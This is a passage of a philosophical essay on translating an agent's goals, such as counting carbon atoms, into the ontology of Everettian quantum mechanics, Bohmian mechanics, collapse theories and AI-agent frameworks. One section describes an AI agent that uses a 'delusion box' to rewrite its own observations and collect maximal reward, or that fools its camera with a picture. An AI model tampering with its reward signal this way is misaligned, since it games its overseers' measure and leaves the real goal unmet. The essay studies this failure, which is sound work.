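Price (2008) argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that Everett's interpretation gives agents something new to have preferences about: the quantum state as a whole. Rationality doesn't determine what people should care about, and "maximise the weighted mean" is itself a way of ranking whole quantum states, so someone who ranks them differently isn't making a mistake.

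He illustrates this with a story in which a shark bites off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A clinic offers to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it. The risks are small, and he is happy to accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the leg from the copy, and leave the copy legless in another ward. He is now much less happy, and it doesn't seem to help if the other ward is on another branch with very low weight.

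According to Price, in a single world we disregard an unlikely victim because we are confident that he won't exist, and the probabilities express how confident we are. On Everett's interpretation the victim certainly will exist, and if others benefit at his expense, "it is real pain, despite its weight". In a weighted sum, small gains for many can always outweigh a great loss for one. Price suggests that people might prefer to set a minimum below which they won't knowingly let any of their successors fall.

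He also gives a case where a preference for equality conflicts with a basic principle of decision theory. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child does worse under the second will and six do better, yet many people would call it worse because it is unjust.

Hilary Greaves replied that the people who share an inheritance are different people from the giver, while an Everettian agent's successors are all the agent. Price answers that decision theory never depended on the beneficiaries being the agent, since someone on their deathbed can have preferences about what happens afterwards and act on them. This answer fits the carbon counter well, because it cares about a box, which is not anyone's future self.

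Wallace thinks Price can get most of what he wants without changing the branch weights. An agent that becomes more concerned about bad branches can assign them lower utility and increase the utility of good branches by less. If the carbon counter valued n atoms at √n, machine A would be worth 3.16 and machine B 0.9 × 3.46 = 3.12, so it would choose A.

The adjustment also makes the agent averse to its own ignorance, which Price's argument gave it no reason to be. Suppose a third machine puts in three atoms if the billionth decimal digit of π is even and five if it is odd. The agent doesn't know the digit, but every branch gets the same number of atoms, so there is no inequality between branches. The old carbon counter was indifferent between this machine and four atoms for certain, but with √n it prefers the four atoms. Such gambles may be rare in practice. Wallace suspects that chaotic everyday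 processes are the main source of branching, and if so, most ordinary gambles spread their results over branches anyway.

An agent that wants to keep the two attitudes apart has to value the spread itself, as the last rule in the table does. No single utility operator can represent this preference in the form Tr(ρÛ), because the variance Tr(ρN̂²) − (Tr ρN̂)² is quadratic in ρ. Valuing the spread also has the unpleasant consequence that the agent refuses some free gains. Suppose k is 0.25, which is enough to make the agent choose A, and the agent has ten atoms on every branch. It is then offered one free extra atom on a branch of weight 0.05. Accepting would raise the weighted mean by 0.05 and the standard deviation from 0 to 0.218, for a penalty of 0.054. The agent therefore refuses, although its future self on that branch would be glad to have the atom. Any positive k leads to such a refusal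 if the weight of the branch is small enough. This is the inheritance case with branches in place of children, but the refusal seems harder to defend here, because a child can find out what the other children received, while nobody on a branch can find out what the other branches received.

Price's minimum raises a different problem if it is absolute. Wallace considers someone who would accept a slightly worse reward to avoid a dire punishment on a branch of any weight, however small. Such preferences violate his continuity axioms. He grants that one could extend the theorem to cover them by allowing infinite utilities, as one would also have to do in classical decision theory. But the agent would be very strange. If an empty box were infinitely bad for the carbon counter, it would trade twelve atoms for one to reduce the weight of an empty box from one part in a trillion to half that. Since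 every machine fails on some branch of tiny weight, the agent would care about little besides reducing the weight of those failures.

The philosopher David Pearce drew practical advice from a worry like Price's, arguing that Everettians should drive ultracautiously to minimise the number of branches on which they injure anyone. Vinding objects in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications* that extreme caution has victims too, such as the people a more effective person would have helped. He adds that a small risk of a very bad outcome would be just as worth avoiding if there were only one world. Both points seem right if the aim is to reduce expected suffering.

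Sean Carroll gives the clearest example of a goal that does change. In Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act In This One?*, an excerpt from his 2019 book, he imagines an experiment with two equally weighted results, one extremely good for everybody in the world and the other slightly good for everybody. Someone who cares only about equality has no objection in a single world, since everybody fares alike whichever result occurs. On Everett's interpretation, people on one branch do much better than people on the other, so the same person might oppose the experiment. Carroll doesn't think that inequality between people in different worlds should matter much, but he accepts that it could. The old goal of equality among everyone didn't specify whether "everyone" included people on other branches, because the question didn't arise in a single world.

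### A lottery for a painkiller

Papineau and Rowe argue in *The MWI and Distributive Justice* (2023) that Everettians, who accept the many-worlds interpretation (MWI), should sometimes act differently from other people even if they keep all the usual probabilities and utilities. They side with Wallace against Price, but their argument doesn't depend on that dispute.

Ann and Bill both have a disease that causes pain for a year. Ann's pain is six units a week and Bill's is four. One dose of a drug is available each week, and it removes one person's pain for that week. Giving Ann every dose relieves 52 × 6 = 312 units. Giving her 60% of the doses and Bill 40% relieves only 270.4 units, but most people would think it fairer. If the extra fairness is worth 100 units, sharing is better by 58.4 units.

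Now suppose the disease lasts only one week and there is only one dose. Giving it to Ann relieves six units. A lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance and Bill a 40% chance relieves 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 units on average. Some philosophers still favour the lottery as fairer to Bill. Papineau and Rowe reject this view for a single world, because people want relief, and a chance of relief is worth nothing to someone who loses. If Bill wins, the doctor has relieved four units when she could have relieved six.

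On Everett's interpretation, both results of a quantum lottery occur. Ann's successor gets the drug on a branch of weight 0.6, and Bill's successor gets it on a branch of weight 0.4. Papineau and Rowe say that the relief has then really gone to both, as it did over the year. The average is still 5.2 against 6, but the lottery now has real fairness to offset the loss of 0.8. If that fairness is worth as much as it was per week in the first case, 100/52 or about 1.9 units, the lottery is better. They don't claim that it always will be.

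In a 2004 seminar, the philosopher Adam Elga suggested the case of a student who prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics on half of the branches and history on the other half. Wallace, who discusses the case, asks what stops the student on a history branch from switching to physics, since this wouldn't harm the one already studying it. If the student would switch, the student can't carry out the plan. If not, then for this student, history chosen as part of such a split is a different outcome from plain history, with a higher utility, and the student is an ordinary maximiser of weighted utility.

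The doctor is in the same position on the branch where Bill wins. She still has the drug and could relieve Ann's six units instead of Bill's four, so she will keep to the result only if "Bill gets it by the lottery" is worth at least two units more to her than "Bill gets it". If we assign all the fairness to that branch, two units at weight 0.4 come to 0.8, exactly the shortfall the lottery has to make up. So whenever the lottery is worth holding, the doctor also has reason to respect it, and her preferences are consistent. But the two extra units depend on Ann getting the drug on another branch, so the doctor has given up the principle that what she wants on one branch doesn't depend on what exists on the others. Mandolesi found this principle hidden in Wallace's axiom of diachronic consistency.

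It is less clear that the lottery is fair to the people it leaves in pain. Over the year, the same Bill has some good weeks and some bad ones, but after the quantum lottery one Bill has relief and another has none, and likewise for Ann. Carroll holds that versions of a person on different branches are separate people, like twins, and that one's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. If so, the Ann who lost can deny that the other Ann's relief settles her claim, for much the same reason as she rejected a mere chance. Papineau and Rowe's argument works only if relief for a successor can settle a claim that belonged to the person before the branching. They assume this rather than argue for it, though it may be true.

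Their argument also depends on branches mattering in proportion to their weight. Someone who agreed with Price that pain is equally real on every branch would have no reason to prefer a 60/40 lottery to one in which Bill gets the drug on branches with a total weight of 0.001. They wouldn't need a lottery at all, because Bill already gets the drug by accident on some branch of tiny weight.

Whether the distribution is fair also depends on which branches the doctor counts. Suppose a quantum event a month ago made Ann the sicker patient on half of the branches, by weight, and Bill the sicker patient on the other half. If every doctor treats the sicker patient, Ann and Bill each get the drug on half of the branches, and each dose relieves six units. Across all these branches, the distribution is already fair without a lottery. A doctor who still thinks she owes Bill a lottery must be counting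 only the branches ahead of her.

### Does value multiply with the branches?

Many people think that two happy people are better than one. If every measurement turns one world into two, it may seem to double whatever is good in it. Fin Moorhouse explores this in an online essay, *Ethics in Many Worlds*. In a simplified model, each world becomes ten every day, and someone can have five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days. By then there will be ten billion copies of them, who will enjoy twenty billion hours in total, so the later visit seems far better. By the same reasoning, an hour at the dentist today would be better than half an hour in ten days, which would cause five billion hours of discomfort. Moorhouse adds that someone who thinks Everett's interpretation unlikely might still have to act on this, because the stakes are so much higher if it is true.

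A carbon counter that reasoned like this would prefer one atom in the box ten days from now to a billion atoms today.

Carroll describes a machine that would exploit the same reasoning. It measures an electron's spin vertically, then horizontally, then vertically again, and so on. Each measurement doubles the number of worlds, so someone who believes that the total happiness in existence is positive, and wants to maximize it, should build the machine and leave it running, even though nobody's life would be any different. Carroll prefers to multiply the value of each branch by its weight. Splitting a branch doesn't change the total weight, so it doesn't change the total value either if both parts contain the same things. The spa visits are then worth five hours and two hours again.

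He points out that physicists already weight branches when they calculate the world's energy, which is conserved only if each branch's energy is multiplied by its weight. The same holds for the number of carbon atoms in a closed box, so an agent that wants as many carbon atoms as possible to exist can use the weighted total from physics.

This argument is weaker when we are adding up people's experiences. Moorhouse points out that the value of a mental state doesn't seem to depend on how much mass or energy it involves. In a comment under the essay, he quotes Lev Vaidman, who writes that he would "feel the same weight, see the same brightness" however small the measure of his existence. If how much an experience matters depends only on what it is like, the weight of its branch should make no difference. Weighting also seems to imply that a person's welfare matters much less today than it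 did yesterday, because every branching reduces the weight of their branch.

When someone on a branch of weight 0.001 compares two plans, that weight multiplies the value of every outcome of both, so it doesn't affect the choice. To compare different days, we have to count every branch that contains the person. If the person survives on all of them, the total weight of those branches is the same today as it was yesterday.

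But the point about what experiences are like remains. Before a measurement, someone might have to choose between a day of pain on a branch of weight 0.01 and five minutes of the same pain on every branch. Multiplied by its weight, the day of pain counts as about fourteen minutes, which is worse, though not by much. Anyone moved by Vaidman's remark may feel that the day of pain is far worse than this comparison suggests. One reader answered Moorhouse that weight replaces the number of people who have an experience and isn't a property of the experience itself. Nobody thinks a headache feels worse when two people have one. This reply makes the weighted total coherent, but it doesn't show that weight is the right replacement for number.

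Moorhouse has another argument that doesn't mention quantum theory. In it, someone takes a conscious machine made of wires and relays and splits every part lengthwise, until there are two complete machines that perform the same computation. There now seem to be two minds, and it sounds absurd to say that both were already in the first machine. If branching is like this, it creates minds. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two machines are in one room, where anybody could count them and switch one off, which nobody can do with branches.

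Others hold that branching creates nothing because the worlds were all there from the start. Vinding quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who counts about 10 to the power 10¹¹⁸ distinguishable states that a region the size of the observable universe could be in at temperatures below 10⁸ kelvin. This number doesn't grow, and Tegmark describes the passage of time as a slide from one state to another. Vinding compares this to an infinite universe containing distant copies of each of us that start out alike and then diverge. On this view, value doesn't grow. But the number of possible states is only an upper limit on the number of different worlds, so someone who thought that the early universe occupied few of these states could accept Tegmark's figure and still believe that the number of worlds has grown.

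### At least one diamond

Suppose an agent only wants its box to contain at least one diamond, so its old utility is 1 if there is one and 0 otherwise. On Everett's interpretation, we might read this goal as "there is a branch on which the box contains a diamond". That is almost always true whatever the agent does, because the tails of wave packets mean that stray carbon atoms come together in the box in the right arrangement on some branch of tiny weight. Only something like a conservation law could prevent this, for example if there weren't enough energy to form a diamond. Under this reading, the agent would value a machine that makes a diamond with weight 0.9 the same as an empty box.

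If we instead require a diamond on every branch, no machine ever succeeds. The guard has the same problem, because it wants its box never to be empty between noon and one, and on some branch of tiny weight the box will be empty at half past twelve.

| Reading of "at least one diamond" | A machine that works with weight 0.9 | A machine that works with weight 0.000001 | No machine |
|---|---|---|---|
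| On some branch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On every branch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total weight of the branches with a diamond | 0.9 | 0.000001 | nearly 0 |

The last reading leads to the same choices as the old goal did when the agent thought of 0.9 as a probability. Applying the old utility on each branch and taking the weighted mean also gives this reading.

Some people nevertheless find the first reading attractive for certain goals. Price thinks an Everettian might like lotteries, since most successors would lose only the price of a ticket and one would be certain to win the jackpot. Carroll mentions a phone app called Universe Splitter, which sends a photon to a beam splitter in a Swiss laboratory and tells the user to do one of two things, depending on where the photon is detected. Someone who can't decide between two options could use it to make sure they chose the better one on at least one branch.

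The gambler wants the jackpot to occur on a branch of reasonable size, or is willing to trade some average wealth for a high peak. Neither goal is met just because the jackpot occurs on some branch. If any branch would do, the gambler wouldn't need to buy a ticket, because on some branch they buy one on a whim and win. Their preference is coherent, but they have to specify how much branch weight is enough.

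Existence goals have a similar problem even without quantum theory. Knutzen argues in *Every History* that if the universe is infinite, then on realistic assumptions every history that the laws of nature allow happens somewhere, and nothing we do changes the moral quality of the world as a whole. He concludes that principles telling us to promote value need a restricted scope. The diamond agent's goal already had a restricted scope, since it wanted a diamond in its own box and diamonds elsewhere didn't count. It can't add "on my branch", because when it chooses, its branch has many successors. The best it can do is care about all of them, which requires a rule for combining them, such as the weighted mean.

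### One's own branch, or all of them?

Even a goal limited to oneself can have several readings. Wallace notes that if branching gives an agent several descendants, their interests can conflict, for example when a bet pays off on only one branch, and the agent has to decide how much priority to give each descendant.

Carroll imagines a philanthropist who offers him a million dollars if an electron's spin turns out to be up, in return for one dollar if it is down. The two results have equal weight. Carroll says he should accept before the measurement, when both results lie in his future. If he has already seen "down" when the philanthropist arrives, only that result is in his past, and he has no reason to hand over a dollar just because another version of him is getting a million.

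The plain carbon counter makes the same choices whether its goal covers all branches or only its own future ones, because it can't affect branches that split off earlier, and they add a fixed amount to the weighted mean. This isn't true of the other rules. For example, an agent that judges by the worst branch anywhere has no reason to prefer any action once one unreachable branch has an empty box.

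An agent that penalises spread can even reverse its choice depending on which branches it includes. Suppose k is 0.25 and the agent must again choose between machines A and B. Looking only at the branches ahead, it scores A at 10 and B at 9.9, and picks A. Now suppose a split yesterday left another branch, of equal weight, on which the box is empty and will stay empty. If the agent includes that branch, A scores 3.75 and B scores 3.91, so it picks B. Its best action then depends on a box that it can neither see nor affect. Anyone who wants the agent to care about spread has to specify which branches to include, because the old goal assumed a single world and doesn't specify them.

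The question is harder when some branches contain no successor of the agent. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) considers events such as a sudden decay of the vacuum, which would kill everybody on a branch before they could notice. Immortalists hold that people who care only about their own experiences should count only the branches on which they are alive, and so should expect to survive. Mortalists, among them Carroll, Papineau and Wallace, count all branches. Carroll adds that people can reasonably object now to being dead later, even if they would not experience it. The paper argues that Deutsch's and Wallace's proof can't settle this dispute, because the proof begins from a given set of rewards and the two sides disagree about whether that set includes oblivion.

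The old goal can often settle whether to count branches where the agent no longer exists. Suppose the carbon counter could add a device to machine B that switches the agent off on the branch with the empty box. If it counted only the branches where it was still running, B's score would rise from 10.8 to 12 without any extra atoms. But its classical utility function counted the atoms in the box whether or not the agent was there to see them, so a translation must include the empty branch. Papineau similarly says that it isn't irrational for people to worry about what will happen to their gardens after they die. If someone cared only about their own experiences, we would have to ask how they ranked being dead against being alive when they believed in one world. If they ranked being dead lower, that ranking carries over to each branch, and the branches where they die count against a plan in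 proportion to their weight. If they had no ranking at all, they also couldn't have said which ordinary risks of death were worth taking.

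## Can the agent avoid translating at all?

All these choices arise because quantum theory does not contain the things the old goal was about. An agent might try to avoid them by adopting a version of quantum theory that still has classical objects, or by restating its goal in terms that no change in physics affects.

### Particles that always have positions

Louis de Broglie presented an early form of Bohm's theory in 1927, and David Bohm independently worked out his own version in 1951. In this theory, a system consists of particles, which always have definite positions, and a wave function, which never collapses. The wave function can be written as ψ = R·e^(iS/ħ), where R is its size and S/ħ its phase at each point. A particle of mass m then has velocity ∇S/m, so it moves faster where the phase changes more quickly from place to place. An atom that passes through two mixers in a row takes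 only one path between them, but the wave takes both and guides the atom back to the side it started from.

Oldofredi (2026), in *Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, notes that the wave also gives the probability of finding the particle in a given place. Schrödinger's equation, the law by which the wave function changes, makes this consistent with the steering. It implies that P = R² satisfies

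∂P/∂t + ∇·(P∇S/m) = 0,

which is the equation for the density of a fluid whose every drop moves with velocity ∇S/m. So if P correctly describes an agent's ignorance about the atom's position at one time, it also does so at every later time.

The carbon counter can therefore keep its old rule for acting under ignorance. An atom in the state α|in⟩ + β|out⟩ is either inside the box or outside it, and the expected count is |α|². In this theory, an atom spread over the two halves of a two-atom box is also really in one half or the other, so it is worth ½, and the off-diagonal entry w of the utility operator is zero.

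The derivation assumes that P was right to begin with, and Bohmians disagree about why it should have been. Valentini (2024), in *De Broglie-Bohm Quantum Mechanics*, treats the Born rule as an equilibrium that particles reach over time, as a gas does. If some matter had not reached this equilibrium, the carbon counter would have to calculate its expected count from the actual distribution of the particles rather than from |α|².

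Bohm's theory works less well for goals about anything other than position. Bohm held that most quantum "observables" describe an interaction between a system and a measuring device rather than a property the system already had. An atom trapped between two walls with a definite energy has a standing wave, so in Bohm's theory it is at rest however high its energy. If the walls are removed, the spreading wave sets the atom in motion, and timing its flight gives the speed that ordinary quantum theory predicts. But de Blanc's agent, which defines temperature by how atoms move, would judge a hot gas of such trapped atoms to be at absolute zero. Supporters of the theory have also argued that particles have no spin, although Oldofredi disagrees.

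Even a Bohmian agent that only counts carbon atoms has some translating left to do. Six protons close together may be a nucleus or may just be passing near each other, and which it is depends on the wave function. The agent also has to decide what the wave function's other branches contain. After a detector records which of two places an atom is in, the particles occupy only one branch, but the wave function still has both. If objects are patterns, as Wallace holds, the unoccupied branch contains carbon atoms too. To exclude them, the agent has to hold that carbon is made of particles and that a wave function without particles doesn't count. That is the natural reading of the old goal, but it is still a decision about what "carbon" means.

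### Objects that collapse by themselves

In 1986, Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed a different theory, which has only the wave function and its random contractions. The counting anomaly was originally raised against this theory. Each particle undergoes a contraction about once every 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years, which multiplies the wave function by a bell-shaped curve about 10⁻⁷ metres wide. The curve's centre is more likely to fall where the wave function is large, so the theory reproduces the Born rule to a very good approximation.

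In a solid object the particles' positions are entangled, so one contraction localises the whole object. The waiting time is therefore inversely proportional to the number of particles.

| Object | Protons and neutrons | Average wait for the first collapse |
|---|---|---|
| One carbon-12 atom | 12 | 26 million years |
| A C₆₀ molecule | 720 | 440,000 years |
| A molecule of 25,000 daltons | 25,000 | 13,000 years |
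| A solid object | 10²³ | a ten-millionth of a second |

A diamond in an equal superposition of two places therefore ends up in one of them, at random, almost at once. The carbon counter can treat this like a coin toss. A collapse only multiplies the wave function by functions of position, and N̂, the number operator for the box, also depends only on position. Averaged over the possible centres, a collapse therefore doesn't change the expected value of N̂, so the agent has no reason to hasten or delay one.

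The theory hardly helps with single atoms. An isolated atom spread over two halves of a box will stay spread out for millions of years, and the theory doesn't determine what that state is worth. The agent still needs a utility operator, and the old goal still doesn't determine w.

The other places don't disappear completely either. Suppose the diamond's two places are a micrometre apart, ten times the width of the curve. One collapse at one place divides the amplitude at the other by e⁵⁰ and its weight by e¹⁰⁰, leaving about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Further collapses shrink the weight more, but it never reaches zero. The carbon counter values 10²³ atoms with this weight at 4 × 10⁻²¹ of an atom. An agent that only wants a diamond to exist in some part of the state is still satisfied whatever it does, and if it sets a minimum weight to prevent this, it faces the counting anomaly.

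### Do these theories cover enough physics?

Wallace objects that collapse theories, like Bohm's, cover only slow particles without radiation, and he calls both "toy theories" in his August 2026 chapter. *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* (Wallace 2022) takes its title from his favourite example. Air molecules scatter blue light more strongly than red, and calculating how much requires a quantum theory of matter and light together. He argues that neither Bohm's theory nor collapse theories can yet supply one. Collapse theories also make different predictions from ordinary quantum theory, so experimenters can test them and have already ruled out many versions.

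Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics, explains why the gap may be hard to close. In *Do We Have Any Viable Solution to the Measurement Problem?* (2023), she argues that a theory with a single real history needs something exact to determine which history that is. Bohm's theory uses the positions of particles. In quantum field theory, however, particle numbers, positions and field values appear only at certain energy scales, and look different or vanish at others.

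She doesn't conclude that Everett was right, because she thinks Everettians have not justified their use of the branch weights either. There may therefore be no adequate solution at present. Among other ideas for further work, she suggests that the basic facts might not be microscopic. Such a theory could suit the carbon counter well if its basic facts were about things like the contents of boxes, but nobody has a complete one.

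Bohmians reply that they have extended the theory further than this suggests. Valentini's overview includes versions for the electromagnetic field, the strong force and the electroweak theory, and Oldofredi also covers several such extensions. Wallace acknowledges "interesting preliminary work" but considers none of it satisfactory. *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?* (2025) describes a further drawback. Relativistic Bohmian theories have to add a preferred way of slicing spacetime into moments, while relativistic collapse theories don't. Defenders answer that Bohm's theory already lets distant events affect one another instantly, so a preferred slicing is no great surprise. DeBrota and List (2026), in *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics*, likewise classify Bohm's theory among those that give up locality.

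An agent that counts carbon should care which extension succeeds, because not all of them keep the particles it counts. In some models, particles have positions but chance events create and destroy them, and the agent can count as before. Others fill even empty space with a "sea" of particles, so the agent would have to count carbon as an excess over the background. If the basic things are fields, there are no particles to count, and the agent again has to look for carbon among patterns.

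### Betting on several theories at once

An agent needn't be certain which theory is true. De Blanc expected a practical agent to have a probability distribution over many ontologies, with its utility function translated into all of them before anyone switches it on. The agent could then average over the theories just as it averages over other things it doesn't know. If p is its probability for a theory with one world, the expected utility of an action a is

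p·U₁(a) + (1 − p)·s·U₂(a),

where U₁ is the agent's utility in the one-world theory and U₂ its utility on Everett's interpretation. The number s sets the scale of U₂ relative to U₁. It makes no difference to an agent that is certain of its theory, but it matters to an uncertain one.

The agent again chooses between machines A (ten atoms for certain) and B (twelve with weight 0.9, otherwise none). If there is only one world, it prefers B by 0.8 atoms. If Everett's interpretation is true, suppose the agent dislikes inequality between branches and subtracts half of the standard deviation from the mean. B then scores 9 and A scores 10, so the agent prefers A by 1. If p is 0.6, the advantage of B is 0.48 − 0.4s, so the agent chooses B if s is 1 and A if s is 2.

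A translation has to agree with the old goal on states that the old description fitted, so a box with ten atoms on every branch should be worth 10 and an empty one 0, just as in a single world. These two values fix the scale, so s is 1. An agent that adds up the atoms on all branches would reject these values, and Everett's interpretation would then dominate its choices, as Moorhouse warned. With ten atoms on each of a billion branches, a one-in-a-thousand probability that Everett's interpretation is true would add ten million atoms to the average, against about ten from the one-world theory.

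An agent could leave a troublesome theory untranslated. Suppose the carbon counter understands its goal only in Bohm's theory and gives every Everettian state the same utility. Like the indifferent agent, it then acts as if it were certain of the one theory in which its goal makes sense, however improbable it thinks that theory is. But Bohm's theory gives the same probabilities for where atoms turn up as ordinary quantum theory does, so the agent would maximise the weighted mean count in the actual box, and its behaviour would look sensible.

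This is about as close as an agent can come to avoiding the translation. It works only if Bohm's theory, or something like it, covers the physics of whatever the agent does, and if the agent considers that theory much more probable than rival hypotheses with classical atoms. It would be odd for an agent to do the right thing only because of a theory it thinks is almost certainly false. Someone who noticed this could adopt the weighted mean as the translation for Everettian states.

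### Goals about perceptions

An agent's sensors stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc points out that an agent can avoid ontological crises if its goal is defined entirely in terms of what it perceives, as in Hutter's AIXI, which maximises the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, and the reward is only a proxy for those. The agent may also try to manipulate whatever produces the reward.

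*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) presents an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that makes this worry precise. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent expects an average of 0.6 if it does its job honestly. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P, since the agent can then give itself a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P is above about 0.71, and it can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. Similarly, a carbon-counting agent that wanted its camera to register as many atoms as possible would do best to show the camera a picture of a diamond.

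Leaving manipulation aside, a goal about perceptions settles several of the earlier questions. An atom in a superposition has no value until the agent looks, and whether carbon-14 counts depends only on what the camera registers. But on Everett's interpretation, the agent's successors on different branches perceive different things, so the agent has to decide how to combine their rewards and whether to count branches where nobody is left to perceive anything.

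Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent learn a model of the world from its observations and calculate utility from that model. He compares this to his confidence that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, though he can't see or hear them. Watching a film doesn't change what he believes about the dogs, so he has no reason to delude himself. Because the designer can't know the model in advance, the goal is given as specifications, such as descriptions or pictures, which the agent tries to match to structures in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

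This gets rid of the delusion box but brings back the carbon counter's original problem. Hibbard's formula sums the utilities of the model's possible hidden histories, weighted by probability, and assumes that exactly one of those histories is real. If the learned model is a quantum state, someone has to say which histories it contains and why their weights should serve as probabilities.

### Goals about concepts

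Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "there is a diamond in the box". He argues against defining utility on complete physical descriptions of the world, which would mean that a goal about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, tables and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from experience. Complete descriptions need not exist, since one can always add another detail to an event.

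The utilities only have to be coherent. For any events E and A,

U(E) = [U(E and A)·P(E and A) + U(E and not A)·P(E and not A)] / P(E).

The carbon counter can easily meet this condition for a diamond in ordinary air. It learns that the diamond contains protons, adds events about protons to its list, and does not change the utilities of the old events.

An isolated atom that starts inside the box and passes through two mixers is a harder case. Let E be "the atom ends up inside" and A be "the atom was inside between the mixers". E is certain, so it is worth 1. But the two histories that lead to E, one through A and one through not-A, have weights of only ¼ each, so the formula makes E worth ½ if we use the weights as probabilities. The agent must therefore not treat E and A as events it can consider together. It needs to know which events don't interfere, and it can learn that only from the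 quantum theory. On Everett's interpretation, it also needs an account of what the probability of E means when E is true on some branches and false on others.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, agreed in a review that the problem of ontology is real, but thought the framework offered "only some hint of a solution". A complete one would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its events and how observations change their utilities. In discussion with Demski, she proposed keeping an ordinary utility function on large-scale states and treating microscopic physics as a more detailed model of how those states change. Demski doubted that people have a single large-scale ontology. He thought they move between several, and that reconciling the values in them takes philosophical work that may never end. The carbon counter's ontology is simple enough, but every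 detailed state still has to correspond to a large-scale state, or to a probability for each, and de Blanc used φ to supply this correspondence.

A commenter on Wei Dai's essay about the coin-collecting robot proposed a more concrete method. If an agent's goal is about things on its map of the world, and the world determines the map, then the goal is already about the world. One process turns the world into a map and another turns the map into a judgement, so composing the two gives a utility for any state of the world.

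This works surprisingly well. Suppose the carbon counter's map comes from a camera and software that together report a number n. Quantum theory describes the pair as a generalised measurement, so the composed utility has the trace form again, with the utility operator Σₙ n·Eₙ, where Eₙ is the matrix for the report n. If the camera registers only where atoms are, w is zero. If the software can't distinguish carbon-14 from carbon-12, both count as carbon. The agent no longer has to guess what the old goal implied about these cases, because its map-making process determines the answers.

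The process's mistakes also affect the values it assigns. If the software mistakes a silicon atom for carbon once in a thousand times, ten million silicon atoms are worth as much as ten thousand carbon atoms, and an agent will collect silicon instead if it is easy enough to collect. Correcting such mistakes requires a standard for carbon that doesn't depend on the camera. The formula also assumes the Born rule. When the camera looks at an atom in the state α|in⟩ + β|out⟩, Everett's interpretation implies that there are two resulting maps, one showing 1 and the other 0. The composed process assigns a value to each map but has no rule for combining the values.

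### Goals about computations

Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, replaces physical objects with computations. The basic facts are what programs output and which of these outputs the universe contains. If someone has calculated the 700th digit of π, the universe contains that digit. An operation called the bridge transform converts an agent's joint beliefs about physics and mathematics into beliefs about which computations are running. An agent is a program too, so "there is a copy of me that saw a diamond" means that the universe contains this program's output for that observation.

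*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tests the idea on a small model in which an agent with a memory tape acts on a quantum system. The agent and the system evolve together without collapse. The Born rule gives probabilities for any measurement of the combined system, but quantum theory gives no joint probabilities for measurements that can't be made together. The agent's beliefs leave those joint probabilities completely open, and it plans for the worst case among them.

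Copies of the agent that have seen different results can then exist side by side, as in Everett's interpretation, but some branches may contain no copy. The probabilities don't exactly match those of the collapse rule, even for one two-state particle and two possible actions, but they do match in the long run. If the agent suffers some loss at each step and can always get from any situation to any other, its lowest achievable average loss approaches what the collapse rule predicts.

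A single irreversible result breaks the agreement. According to the post, the framework then typically gives more weight to the better branches than the Born rule does. Machine B is such a case if its first result permanently fixes the contents of the box. An agent of this kind could value the machine above its weighted mean of 10.8 atoms, and might prefer it to eleven atoms for certain. The framework therefore answers the question about branches, but its answer differs from the one Wallace's axioms support.

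The framework can also guide choices where decoherence fails. In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. If the friend thinks her measurement collapsed the state, she will predict the wrong odds for Wigner's result, and she may choose the wrong action if she cares about it. The infra-Bayesian friend chooses the action that is best when nothing has collapsed.

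But the carbon counter can't simply adopt the framework, because carbon atoms are not computations. The post acknowledges that converting ordinary goals into this form can be difficult. In a comment on the post, one of the people involved in the work argues that converting goals into utility operators poses the same difficulty, and that de Blanc's method can't supply the operator because it wasn't built for models like the quantum world.

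One could look for the computation that a carbon atom carries out and count how often it runs. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a diamond would then count as much as a real diamond, but the old goal referred to physical carbon in a box. Another commenter objected similarly to reducing the world to information, remarking that drinking wine is not the same as reading its label.

Under the original framework, an agent also cannot prefer that a computation not run. This rules out some goals that caused no problems in classical physics. The guard wants its box never to be empty, but if an empty box is one more computation, the guard could not rate a plan lower for creating one. A later version drops the restriction, but according to the comment, the results about quantum theory still need to be checked for that version.
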